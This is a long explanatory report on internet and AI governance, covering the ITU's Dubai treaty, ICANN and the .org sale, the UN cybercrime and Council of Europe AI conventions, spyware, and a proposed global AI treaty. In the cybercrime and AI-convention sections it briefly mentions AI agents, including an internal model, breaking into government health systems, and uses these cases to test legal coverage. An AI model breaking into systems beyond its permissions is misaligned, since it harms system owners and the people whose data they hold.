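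The United States, Britain and their allies kept the internet out of the treaty itself, but it appeared in a non-binding resolution that Russia proposed, which is printed in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013). According to the resolution, "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". It also instructed the secretary-general to support the multistakeholder model as described in paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN summit document. Pepper and Sharp point out that this paragraph leaves public policy on the internet to governments and their organisations and gives companies and civil society no part in it.

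The way the resolution passed caused as much anger as its content. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, reported from Dubai that the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked late at night for a "sense of the room". Delegates raised their name plates, and he declared that the majority had adopted the text. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and its secretary-general had said it would do so in Dubai.

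A formal vote followed the next night. Delegates were discussing a sentence in the preamble that committed states to respect human rights when they applied the treaty. Some delegates wanted to add a right of member states to access international telecommunication services, an idea from Sudan and Cuba, which had US sanctions in mind. One delegation objected that human rights belong to individuals, not states, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International*. Iran called for a vote, the addition passed, and the chair declared the whole treaty approved. The United States then announced it would not sign.

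In Dubai, 89 of the 144 eligible states signed, including Russia, China, Brazil and many Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe. Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia did not sign either, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

The treaty they refused was much milder than the early proposals. It did not mention the internet, and its first article excluded the content of communications. Under one clause, states would "endeavour" to keep networks secure, and under another, they would try to limit unsolicited bulk messages. Some African governments wanted the second clause because spam used up much of their international bandwidth. Opponents feared it would legitimise filtering, because governments would have to inspect messages to identify spam.

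eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* blames the walkout on late wording that would have extended the treaty to the internet. Pepper and Sharp think the clause on states' access did more damage than any other disagreement. Their explanation seems the better one, because the treaty text left the internet out and the access clause came too late for delegates to consult their capitals. But they also worked for a company with a commercial interest in how the internet is regulated.

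The practical effects were small. According to Digital Watch's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)*, the conference left the 2012 rules in force for the countries that signed them and the 1988 rules in force for the rest. Traffic kept flowing between the two groups because both versions let operators make their own arrangements.

Attempts to reopen the treaty have continued. In January 2026 an ITU expert group considered proposals from Belarus, Tajikistan and several Russian organisations to revise the regulations and call another world conference, according to RCC (2026), a regional organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that African countries proposed changes to the review process in November, two days before the ITU's four-yearly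 Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha.

Of the 179 states that attended in Doha, 158 signed the conference's final documents. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that they agreed to support work on AI standards and to protect submarine cables and other infrastructure. But the ITU did not announce how they had settled the dispute over the telecommunications treaty. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that only authorised users could open the provisional text.

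### Whose control threatens liberty?

Opponents of a larger role for the ITU argue that only governments vote there and that many of them censor their citizens. After the late-night decision in Dubai, an American industry group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned against giving politicians more say over the internet than the engineers who built it. In a statement published by IFEX (2012), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 said many people saw the treaty as an attempt to take over the internet.

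Under the ITU's treaty, a state that suspends international telecommunication services must notify the secretary-general, who tells the other members. The treaty's article on suspension does not require the state to give a reason, and it gives the people cut off no way to appeal.

However, governments can censor without any help from the ITU. China built its system for blocking foreign websites while the 1988 treaty was in force, and the Western refusal to sign in 2012 did not stop later shutdowns elsewhere. The proposals about names and addresses were more dangerous, because a body that controls the top of the naming system could make a site hard to reach everywhere, not just in one country.

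Supporters of the ITU reply that the US government already had a special position. In 2012 the Department of Commerce still had to approve every change to the internet's central list of domains. ICANN was subject to American courts and sanctions, and American companies earned much of the money. Six months after Dubai, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting from internet companies and cables. ICANN had no part in that surveillance, but the leaks damaged Washington's claim to be a neutral guardian.

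Touré also defended the Dubai treaty by arguing that its signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those still offline. This is a fair complaint about who had influence over the internet, but a weaker argument for giving governments the final say, because many of those people could not vote their governments out.

There are also more than two sides. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an American model that defers to companies, a European one that regulates to protect rights such as privacy, and a Chinese one based on state control. Most European countries wanted stricter rules for the internet than the United States did, but they evidently did not want the ITU to write them, since they too refused to sign in Dubai.

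### How ICANN binds companies without a treaty

When someone types a web address, their computer has to find the matching numerical address. The search starts from the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .de, and the servers that hold its records. ICANN manages the contents of this file. Almost all of the world's networks use it, though no law requires them to, because the same name could lead to different sites if they used different lists. ICANN also allocates large blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators.

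ICANN's power over the sale of names comes from a chain of contracts:

1. ICANN signs an agreement with a registry, the organisation that runs a domain such as .com or .org. The registry gets its place in the root zone and accepts ICANN's rules in return.
2. The registry sells names through registrars, the shops of the domain business. Each registrar needs ICANN's accreditation and signs its own agreement with ICANN.
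3. The registrar has to include certain terms in its contract with each customer. Customers must give accurate contact details, for example, and accept a set procedure if a trademark owner accuses them of taking a name in bad faith.
4. Registries and registrars promise in advance to follow certain policies that ICANN adopts later. Companies, non-profits and other participants draft these policies in ICANN's working groups, and its board approves them. ICANN can therefore change a rule worldwide without renegotiating thousands of contracts.
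5. If a company breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, ICANN can end its contract. It can move a registrar's customers to a competitor or give a domain to another registry.

Suppose a Japanese company complains that someone in Brazil has registered its brand as a .com name. The dispute can be settled without either government having to act. An independent panel reads both sides' arguments, and if the company wins, the registrar transfers the name after ten business days unless the registrant files a lawsuit.

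Both p and c from the earlier game are high here. Anyone can check whether the registrar has transferred the name, and a registrar that loses its accreditation loses that business.

The system is much weaker for national domains such as .uk and .ru. Many of the organisations that run them have only a loose agreement with ICANN and mostly follow local law and policy. ICANN's bylaws also forbid it to regulate online content. When Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's domains from the root zone after the 2022 invasion, ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral. The refusal protected both ordinary Russians' access to independent information and the Russian state's websites.

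### The end of American oversight

ICANN began work in 1998 with the US government's backing, and from 2000 it managed the root zone under a contract with the Department of Commerce. ICANN processed each change request, the department authorised it, and the American company Verisign edited the root zone file. Other governments disliked the department's role, even if the US government treated it as a formality, because it gave one country a possible veto over everyone's domains.

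In March 2014 the department offered to give up this role if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement. It set several conditions and ruled out any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. The participants delivered their plan two years later. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans argued that it would help authoritarian governments gain control of the internet, and four American states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

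Without the department, somebody else had to be able to discipline ICANN's board. New bylaws gave that job to an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent the regional address registries, the managers of national domains, the groups that make policy for domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. Acting together, they can:

- remove individual directors or the whole board
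- reject budgets and strategic plans
- block ordinary changes to the bylaws and decide whether to approve changes to the most important ones
- take ICANN to an independent panel, which can issue a binding ruling that it has broken its bylaws.

Recalling ICANN's whole board requires the support of four groups, with no more than one opposed, so neither governments nor the domain industry can do it alone. This threshold makes capture harder, but it also makes it slow and difficult to remove a board that has strayed from its mission.

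### The attempted sale of .org

The first big test of the new arrangements came in November 2019, when the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. The society, an American non-profit that promotes the internet, is one of the multistakeholder model's strongest defenders. Charities and campaign groups around the world use .org, which had more than 10 million names.

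The society would have exchanged its yearly income from .org for a large endowment. Ethos would have gained customers who could not easily leave, since a charity that changes its web address risks losing donors. Months earlier, ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices despite thousands of public objections. Fadi Chehadé, a former ICANN chief executive, was advising Ethos, and another former ICANN executive worked there. These ties do not prove wrongdoing, but Ethos needed ICANN's approval for the purchase.

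The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and hundreds of non-profits campaigned against the sale. Members of the US Congress and UN human rights experts also raised concerns. The critics feared that prices would rise and that an owner under pressure to make money might suspend sites that powerful governments or companies disliked.

Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years and to create a council with a veto over some policies on free expression and personal data. Under that limit, a wholesale price of 10 dollars could have risen to 21.44 dollars. With 10 million names and no loss of customers, the increase would have been worth about 114 million dollars a year.

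The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, which allowed ICANN to block the sale. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises non-profits in the state, wrote to ICANN in April 2020 urging it to refuse consent. The board refused two weeks later. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company answerable to investors, and to the deal's $360 million of debt.

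The Empowered Community's formal powers played little part because they covered ICANN's own board, budget and rules, not who owned a registry. Supporters of the multistakeholder model can argue that public protest and an ordinary contract protected .org. But it's hard to know whether the board would have refused without Becerra's letter, so an official elected only by Californians may have decided .org's future four years after Washington gave up its oversight of ICANN.

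### Linking internet governance to AI

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed a 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the two-part summit that produced the Tunis Agenda. The outcome reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, as the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) notes. The forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss the internet but do not negotiate rules.

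The old dispute over governments' role continues under the new arrangements. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), published by DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, reports that an expert meeting recommended a "Government Dialogue" within the forum's existing sessions rather than a separate track for governments, which some participants feared would eventually turn the forum into a negotiating body.

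The review also strengthened a coordinating group of 31 UN organisations. The ITU leads the group's secretariat. A proposal to give the group an advisory body of non-government members failed to win a majority in December. In May 2026 the group itself created a smaller version, a consultation group of 15 to 20 people.

DENIC describes two views of what internet governance can teach AI governance. People from the internet community tend to think principles such as openness and shared decision-making can carry over. Others, often from AI companies and computer science, reply that AI has nothing like the domain name system, which needs central coordination to work. The second group has the stronger case on enforcement. ICANN can discipline a registry because the registry needs its place in the root zone, but a trained model works without an entry in any central list. The first group's principles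 could still help decide who has a say in an AI body, whatever its powers.

Internet governance and AI governance have few formal links so far. In May 2026 EuroDIG, a European internet governance meeting, proposed that the forum's advisory group and the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which each have 40 members, exchange non-voting representatives. Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the AI panel, had helped to lead another of the forum's bodies, but DENIC found no other internet governance experts on the panel. The advisory group met in Nairobi in June and deferred the proposal to a later meeting.

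## Two treaties on surveillance and rights: the UN cybercrime convention and the Council of Europe AI convention

Governments decide through their own criminal law whose emails the police may read, and two recent treaties affect how they do it. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime would require countries that join it to have certain surveillance powers and use them in each other's investigations. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would require countries that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

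Neither treaty creates inspectors or a licensing body. Members would implement both through national law, so much depends on how precisely each article states their obligations.

### How a Russian proposal became a UN treaty

Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* reports that in 2019 Russia and 17 co-sponsors proposed a UN committee to draft a cybercrime treaty. The General Assembly agreed by 79 votes to 60, with most Western states opposed. Moscow also wanted the treaty to cover subversion and discrediting the authorities, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but the final treaty is about hacking and fraud.

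The final text requires members to outlaw eleven kinds of conduct, including breaking into computers, intercepting private data, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and sharing intimate images without consent. The hacking offences require intent, so they may not cover some break-ins by AI agents. In the Medicare case, for example, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that any person intended the break-in.

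At the last negotiating session in the summer of 2024, Iran called for votes to delete a clause stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Sizzltek Wiki's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that 23 states supported the deletion, including Russia, India and Venezuela. The proposal failed, and the clause is now in Article 6. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus that December.

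### The powers that members must have

The text of the treaty, printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires each member to give its authorities these powers:

- They can order a company to preserve particular emails, files or records for up to 90 days, and national law may let them renew the order. This stops anyone from deleting the data but does not let the police read it.
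- They can order people and companies in the country to hand over stored data, and they can search computers there. A foreign company that offers services in the country must hand over details that identify its customers.
- They can collect traffic data in real time. Traffic data shows who contacted whom, when, for how long and by what route, but not what they said.
- They can intercept the content of messages as people send them. National law decides which crimes are serious enough to justify this.

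Article 23 requires members to extend most of these powers beyond the eleven offences to any crime committed with a computer and to electronic evidence of any crime. Police investigating a burglary could therefore use them to obtain a suspect's location records.

International requests have a narrower scope. A member can ask for electronic evidence of the eleven offences and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

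### One request from start to finish

Suppose police want the emails of a journalist who published leaked documents about a minister. Their country punishes publishing such documents with up to five years in prison. The journalist's email provider is in a second country, where publishing them is legal. Both countries belong to the convention and have no older legal assistance treaty with each other.

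1. The police call the second country's contact point, which must be available at all hours, and ask it to have the emails preserved. They name the offence, summarise the facts and explain that a formal request will follow.
2. The second country has the company keep a copy for at least 60 days, and it must be able to oblige the company to keep quiet about it. It cannot normally refuse on the ground that the journalist's conduct is legal there, unless it has reserved the right to do so. It can refuse if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, or if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case. It can also refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the police are pursuing her for her political opinions.
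3. The first country sends a formal request for the emails. Five years is above the four-year threshold, so the request is within the treaty's scope.
4. The second country decides whether to help. It can now refuse simply because the conduct is not a crime there. The grounds from the preservation stage still apply, and it need not transfer personal data if this would break its data protection law. It must give reasons for any refusal.
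5. If it agrees, its own authorities obtain the emails from the company. Whether a judge has to approve the order, and whether the company can challenge it, depends on national law.
6. The first country receives the emails. It needs the second country's consent to use them in any other case, except to disclose evidence that helps a defendant.

Under Article 5 of the UN cybercrime convention, which protects sovereignty, one country's police have no right to collect emails in another country's territory. The duty to help is weaker for live surveillance, because members only have to "endeavour" to intercept messages for one another, as far as their laws and other treaties allow.

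A government that respected press freedom would probably refuse the request for the journalist's emails. But the grounds for refusal mostly allow a government to refuse without requiring it to, so one that shared the police's dislike of the journalist could send everything. The human rights articles are supposed to prevent this. Article 6 requires members to apply the convention consistently with "their obligations under international human rights law", and Article 24 applies each country's domestic safeguards to its handling of foreign requests.

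The word "their" weakens Article 6 because states have different human rights obligations. China and Saudi Arabia have both signed the cybercrime convention, but China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and Saudi Arabia has not signed it. Some human rights rules bind every state through custom, but it is harder to show exactly what those rules require when a state searches email.

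### The dispute over its dangers

Human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that the convention will help governments pursue their critics abroad. They object most to the four-year threshold, because a government can make an offence "serious" by lengthening the sentence for it. Uganda, which has signed the convention, punishes same-sex relations with life imprisonment, so it could ask another country for a person's messages as evidence. A country with a similar law could not refuse on the ground that the conduct was legal there. The clause on persecution mentions sex, race, religion and political opinions but not sexual orientation, although a UN human rights committee has interpreted "sex" in another treaty to include it.

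The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and Meta, has called the convention a surveillance treaty. A company may be ordered to hand over a customer's data in secret, and the treaty itself gives the company no right to challenge the order. Companies and rights groups also worry about Article 28, under which a state can order anyone who understands how a system works to give investigators the information they need for a search. The order must be reasonable, but critics fear that governments will use such orders to make engineers reveal passwords or security flaws.

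Security researchers fear prosecution because they often look for flaws in systems without the owner's permission. The UN cybercrime convention exempts tools for authorised testing. It also allows, but doesn't require, states to limit the crime of illegal access to people with dishonest intent, as Azerbaijan has chosen to do.

Supporters reply that criminals already benefit from slow legal assistance. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) argues that evidence from abroad can take months or years to arrive, which gives online fraud gangs time to move their money and destroy their servers. It reports that Indonesia lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025. Preserving a foreign server's records quickly could matter a great deal to an Indonesian fraud victim, even if the formal request takes another year.

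They also point to the safeguards. *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*, a column in the Honduran newspaper La Prensa, emphasises that investigative powers come with oversight, clear limits and access to remedies. This is a generous reading of Article 24, which requires safeguards that protect human rights and respect proportionality but requires judicial or other independent review only "as appropriate".

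A better argument for the convention is that two repressive governments can already exchange a dissident's emails without a treaty, and a government that wants to protect the dissident can still refuse. But the convention would matter most where the government receiving the request has no strong view. A small justice ministry that receives a request from a powerful neighbour would have to preserve the data quickly, decide whether the case was political and justify any refusal. It might find it easier to comply, particularly if nobody outside the two governments knew about the request.

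### Three ratifications out of forty

The first signatories signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the signing a historic step toward a safer digital world, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). By 25 September 2026, 94 states and the European Union had signed, according to a count based on the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and its log of later changes. Germany, Canada, India and the Netherlands signed in 2026, but the United States and Japan had not signed by that date.

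The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified or otherwise formally joined it. Signing alone does not make it binding. In November, La Prensa counted only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Meduza expected the Russian government to send the treaty, with reservations, to parliament by the end of 2026.

The first three states to ratify the treaty all used their right to opt out of its procedure for settling disputes. Under that procedure, set out in Article 63, a member can take a dispute to arbitration and then, if the two sides cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration, to the International Court of Justice. Qatar, one of the three, also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which are among the treaty's most popular provisions, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law and its social values.

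Once the convention is in force, a conference of its members will review how they apply it, but the conference has no power to fine or suspend a member. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on its rules of procedure. They were divided over how far civil society groups could take part, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, so a group that documented the misuse of requests might be unable to name the government responsible.

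Governments are already discussing an additional protocol. Anjum and Abdalla report that China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, content about history, and any other intentional act that causes substantial harm through computers. It would bring back much of what Russia failed to obtain in the original negotiations. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees a UN meeting planned for January 2027 as another opportunity for Russia to pursue control over information.

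The rules on protocols offer some protection against a bloc of governments taking control of the process. The conference cannot adopt a protocol until the convention has at least 60 members, and if consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting must approve. With 60 members voting, 40 could pass a protocol and 21 could block it. A protocol would bind only the members that joined it. Still, democracies that stayed out of the convention would have no vote, and a UN protocol on "extremism" would make it easier for the governments that joined it to present censorship as ordinary police cooperation.

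### The older Budapest Convention

The UN negotiators borrowed many powers from the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. SIRIUS Project's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* notes that they also borrowed its division of data into customer details, traffic and content. The older treaty is broader in one respect, since members can request electronic evidence of any crime, however minor. But it lets them refuse requests about political offences, and a country outside the Council of Europe needs the existing members' agreement to join. Russia never joined. It objected to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another member state with the consent of someone with lawful authority to disclose it. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) counts 82 members as of May 2026, with 13 other states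 invited. Ratification of the treaty's 2022 protocol, which aims to speed up the exchange of evidence, has also been slow. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, 52 states had signed the protocol by December 2025, but only two had ratified it.

### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. A framework convention sets general goals and lets members choose how to meet them. This one covers AI systems from design to retirement, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

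A member must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, follow principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Suppose a city uses AI to decide which families receive housing benefit. The city would have to assess the system's risks before using it and keep checking them afterwards. If the system could significantly affect people's rights, the authorities would have to document how it worked. A family that lost its benefit would need an effective way to complain and enough information to challenge the decision. The state must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, but it can decide that no ban is needed.

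Under the Council of Europe (2024) text, members can vary these measures according to how severe and likely the harm is. A spelling checker in the housing office would need much less attention than the benefits system. This flexibility is sensible for a technology with so many uses, but it makes it hard to show that a government has done too little.

For private companies, a member can either apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. It must declare its choice and can change it later. If the housing system belonged to a private landlord, one member might require a full risk assessment while another relied on existing discrimination law.

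The choice was a compromise. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's coverage of public and private users to its origin as an international agreement negotiated in the Council of Europe. The United States, which is not a member of the Council, took part in the talks and opposed binding rules for companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, has since urged governments to commit to covering the private sector fully, according to Kris Yotam Wiki's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

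Members don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and points out that it applies whoever carries out the activity, so a private contractor analysing messages for an intelligence agency could be exempt too. The agency would still have to respect other international law, including human rights treaties, but members don't have to apply the convention's own duties to some of the AI systems most likely to be used for mass surveillance.

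The convention also excludes national defence and research on systems not yet made available for use. The research exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an internal model that broke into a government health portal, depending on whether it put anyone's rights at risk.

### Reports instead of inspectors

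Members must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. Each member also needs at least one independent body with enough expertise and money to oversee compliance at home. Verification depends on what governments report and what their own oversight bodies find, because the conference has no inspectors. It also cannot impose penalties. In the earlier game, the reports would raise p somewhat but leave c close to zero, apart from the embarrassment of a bad review.

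The AI convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The first to sign included Britain, Norway, Israel, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. No signatory had ratified it by June 2025, when the European Commission proposed that the EU do so (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Under the draft decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, the EU would carry out the convention only through its own law, chiefly the AI Act. Ratification would therefore add few duties for companies selling AI in Europe beyond those already in the Act.

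### Where the duties are precise

The two treaties differ in how much they leave to national law, as these articles show.

| Article | What a member must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention, 41 | Keep a contact point open at all hours | Which agency runs it |
| UN convention, 42 | Preserve data for another member for at least 60 days | Whether one of the few grounds for refusal applies |
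| UN convention, 30 | Be able to intercept messages | Which serious crimes justify interception |
| UN convention, 24 | Protect human rights and respect proportionality | When a judge or other independent body reviews an order |
| AI convention, 3 | Cover public authorities and address risks from companies | Which measures apply to companies, and whether to cover national security |
| AI convention, 14 | Provide effective remedies for human rights violations | Who hears complaints and what they can order |
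| AI convention, 16 | Assess and reduce risks | How to measure risk and whether to ban anything |
| AI convention, 24 | Report within two years | How much to reveal, within the conference's rules |

The most precise duties concern police cooperation. A government can easily tell whether another country's contact point answered the phone or whether an email was preserved for 60 days, but it is much harder to prove that a remedy was ineffective or that a risk assessment was careless. The UN convention sets out in detail what the police must be able to do, but leaves each government to decide much of how to restrain them.

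Precise rules don't guarantee compliance, and vague ones can gain force if a court interprets them. People in Council of Europe countries can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting legal remedies at home. In 2021 the court found that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, even though the privacy article in the European Convention on Human Rights is much shorter and more general than most surveillance laws. Such a court could also use the AI convention to help interpret older rights.

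However, the court depends on governments to obey it. In 2024 it ruled that Russia had violated a Telegram user's privacy with a law that could force the messaging service to weaken its encryption. Russia had left the Council of Europe two years earlier and did not change the law. No equivalent court covers China, which has signed the UN convention, or the United States, which has not.

### Spyware and the limits of a voluntary code

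Governments can sometimes read messages without a company's cooperation by using commercial spyware, which can take control of a phone and copy messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The UN convention outlaws the sale of hacking tools intended for crimes, but a company that sells spyware to a police force can argue that the force has a legal right to use it. The AI convention's exemption for national security would cover many intelligence agencies that add AI to spyware.

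Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with this market. It brings together governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code for states. Governments that endorse the code promise to control exports, check the companies they buy from, supervise their own use of spyware and support victims. More than 20 governments endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies began, did not.

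A voluntary code has some advantages over a treaty. Governments agreed on this one in little more than a year, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and they could be more specific about spyware than 190 countries would have been. A government that endorses the code can write its promises into purchasing contracts and refuse to buy from companies that sell to repressive states. If enough large customers did this, they could change the industry's behaviour.

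The code did not prevent or resolve a scandal in Italy, which takes part in the process. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users in more than 20 countries that someone had targeted them with spyware from Paragon, a company founded in Israel. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, an Italian newspaper editor, and two founders of a charity that rescues migrants at sea. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found traces of the spyware on the founders' phones. That June an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had surveilled the two men with official authorisation. It found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato, so it remained unclear who had.

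Nobody could use the code to make the Italian government or Paragon open their records, and it gave Cancellato no right to compensation. WhatsApp had more success with national law. It sued another Israeli company, NSO Group, which had used the messaging service to attack about 1,400 devices in 2019, and in October 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users.

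## One organisation for AI and secure communications: the Harnessing AI Risk proposal

Many governments buy spyware, but no international organisation builds or certifies phones that can resist it. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur, wants states to create such an organisation by treaty. The same treaty would ban dangerous AI and set up a shared laboratory to build safe AI. Guerreschi puts AI and secure communications in one treaty because he thinks diplomats cannot negotiate fairly over AI while foreign intelligence agencies can read their messages.

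His Trustless Computing Association, a non-profit in Geneva, launched the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative in March 2023. "Trustless" describes technology that people can check for themselves instead of taking it on trust.

### Backers and progress

Since 2024 Guerreschi has mainly worked through the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an Italian non-profit named after the 1946 plan. According to Guerreschi, its ten member organisations include PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. The coalition spends about 7,500 dollars a month. Its main funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The coalition credits the fund in *The ASI Race* (2026), a draft programme for a symposium in Rome. The fund gave 60,000 dollars in 2025 and awarded another 45,000 in 2026.

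The coalition does not claim that any state has adopted the proposal. In the Trustless Computing Association's 2024 fact sheet, *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, Guerreschi aimed for three to seven states to join by December 2024 and at least 15 by November 2025. He had met several ambassadors in Geneva and reported formal interest from a regional organisation, but only NGOs joined.

In 2025 the coalition stopped seeking support from many states and began trying to persuade people close to President Donald Trump that he should lead a treaty with China. Guerreschi now writes that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 countries would not matter without the United States and China. This is a large retreat from his original plan, in which smaller states would start on their own.

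### Three agencies

Guerreschi set out his first design in June 2023, in the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk*. The design has three agencies under a common system of governance.

**A global AI laboratory** would hold the most advanced AI. Members would hand over their best models, intellectual property and researchers, including those in military programmes. They would also have to criminalise work on dangerous AI projects abroad, and they might conscript experts. In return, members and their companies would share the laboratory's inventions on equal terms. The laboratory would build only AI whose chance of causing extinction or a severe catastrophe over the next 100 years is below one in a million, or a similarly tiny figure.

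Nobody could confirm that figure from experience. As a rule of thumb, if something has never happened in n trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3 ÷ n. Each trial here lasts a century, so supporting a limit of one in a million would take three million centuries without a catastrophe. The laboratory would have to rely on theoretical arguments about its models, and whoever judged those arguments would decide what AI the world could have.

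The Trustless Computing Association's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* puts the laboratory's initial cost at 15 billion dollars or more. To stay at the forefront, the laboratory would need five to ten times as much money each year as the year before, unless AI became much cheaper to build. At that rate, it would need between 375 billion and 1.5 trillion dollars in its third year.

**An AI safety agency** would enforce a ban on dangerous AI everywhere else. It would need the power to monitor researchers and large data centres, and it would coordinate national intelligence and police agencies. States and companies that broke the ban would face severe embargoes or even joint military strikes on their facilities.

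**An IT security agency** would develop and certify secure phones and cloud services, at first for people such as diplomats, scientists and journalists, and eventually for everyone. It would also certify the systems that keep advanced AI under control, such as security monitoring and software updates. In the meantime, it could regulate social media and AI services, for example by requiring them to verify users' identities as banks do. Users could still use pseudonyms, but the provider would know who they were.

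Each agency depends on the others. States have little reason to accept the ban unless the laboratory gives them something in return, and the laboratory would struggle to keep its lead if rivals ignored the ban. The safety agency needs equipment that all members can inspect, so that they trust its evidence of violations. This mutual dependence makes the organisation hard to start, because negotiators would need the secure phones before there is an agency to make them.

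Like Guerreschi's proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would confine the most dangerous work to one place. Only an international joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI.

### Writing the treaty

Guerreschi blames the weakness of many treaties on negotiations that require unanimity. He wants a constituent assembly instead, which is a meeting with a mandate to write a founding charter. An earlier page with the same title as the fact sheet, the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, sets out the main rules:

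1. Seven or more diverse states agree on the assembly's mandate and on how to elect its delegates. States that join early receive temporary economic and voting advantages.
2. Citizens of the participating states elect 20 per cent of the delegates directly, and a lottery selects another 5 per cent.
3. Votes depend mainly on each state's population and GDP. The weight of GDP falls to zero as literacy and internet access spread.
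4. The assembly decides by majority or supermajority. Guerreschi's model for ratification is the US Constitution, which needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states.
5. The United States and China can join at any time, but neither takes part until both have joined.

The treaty would also require a new assembly to review the charter about every ten years.

Suppose population and GDP count equally towards votes and only two states take part. State A has 100 million people and a GDP of 500 billion dollars, while State B has 10 million people and a GDP of 1 trillion dollars. A starts with 62 per cent of the votes and B with 38 per cent. Once GDP no longer counts, B has only 9 per cent. Rich states would foresee this, so the rule could put off the countries whose money the laboratory needs.

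### How well the American precedent fits

Virginia invited all the states to the Annapolis Convention of 1786, but delegates from only five took part. Guerreschi incorrectly describes it as two states inviting three others. The Annapolis delegates called for a larger convention, and twelve states sent delegates to Philadelphia in 1787.

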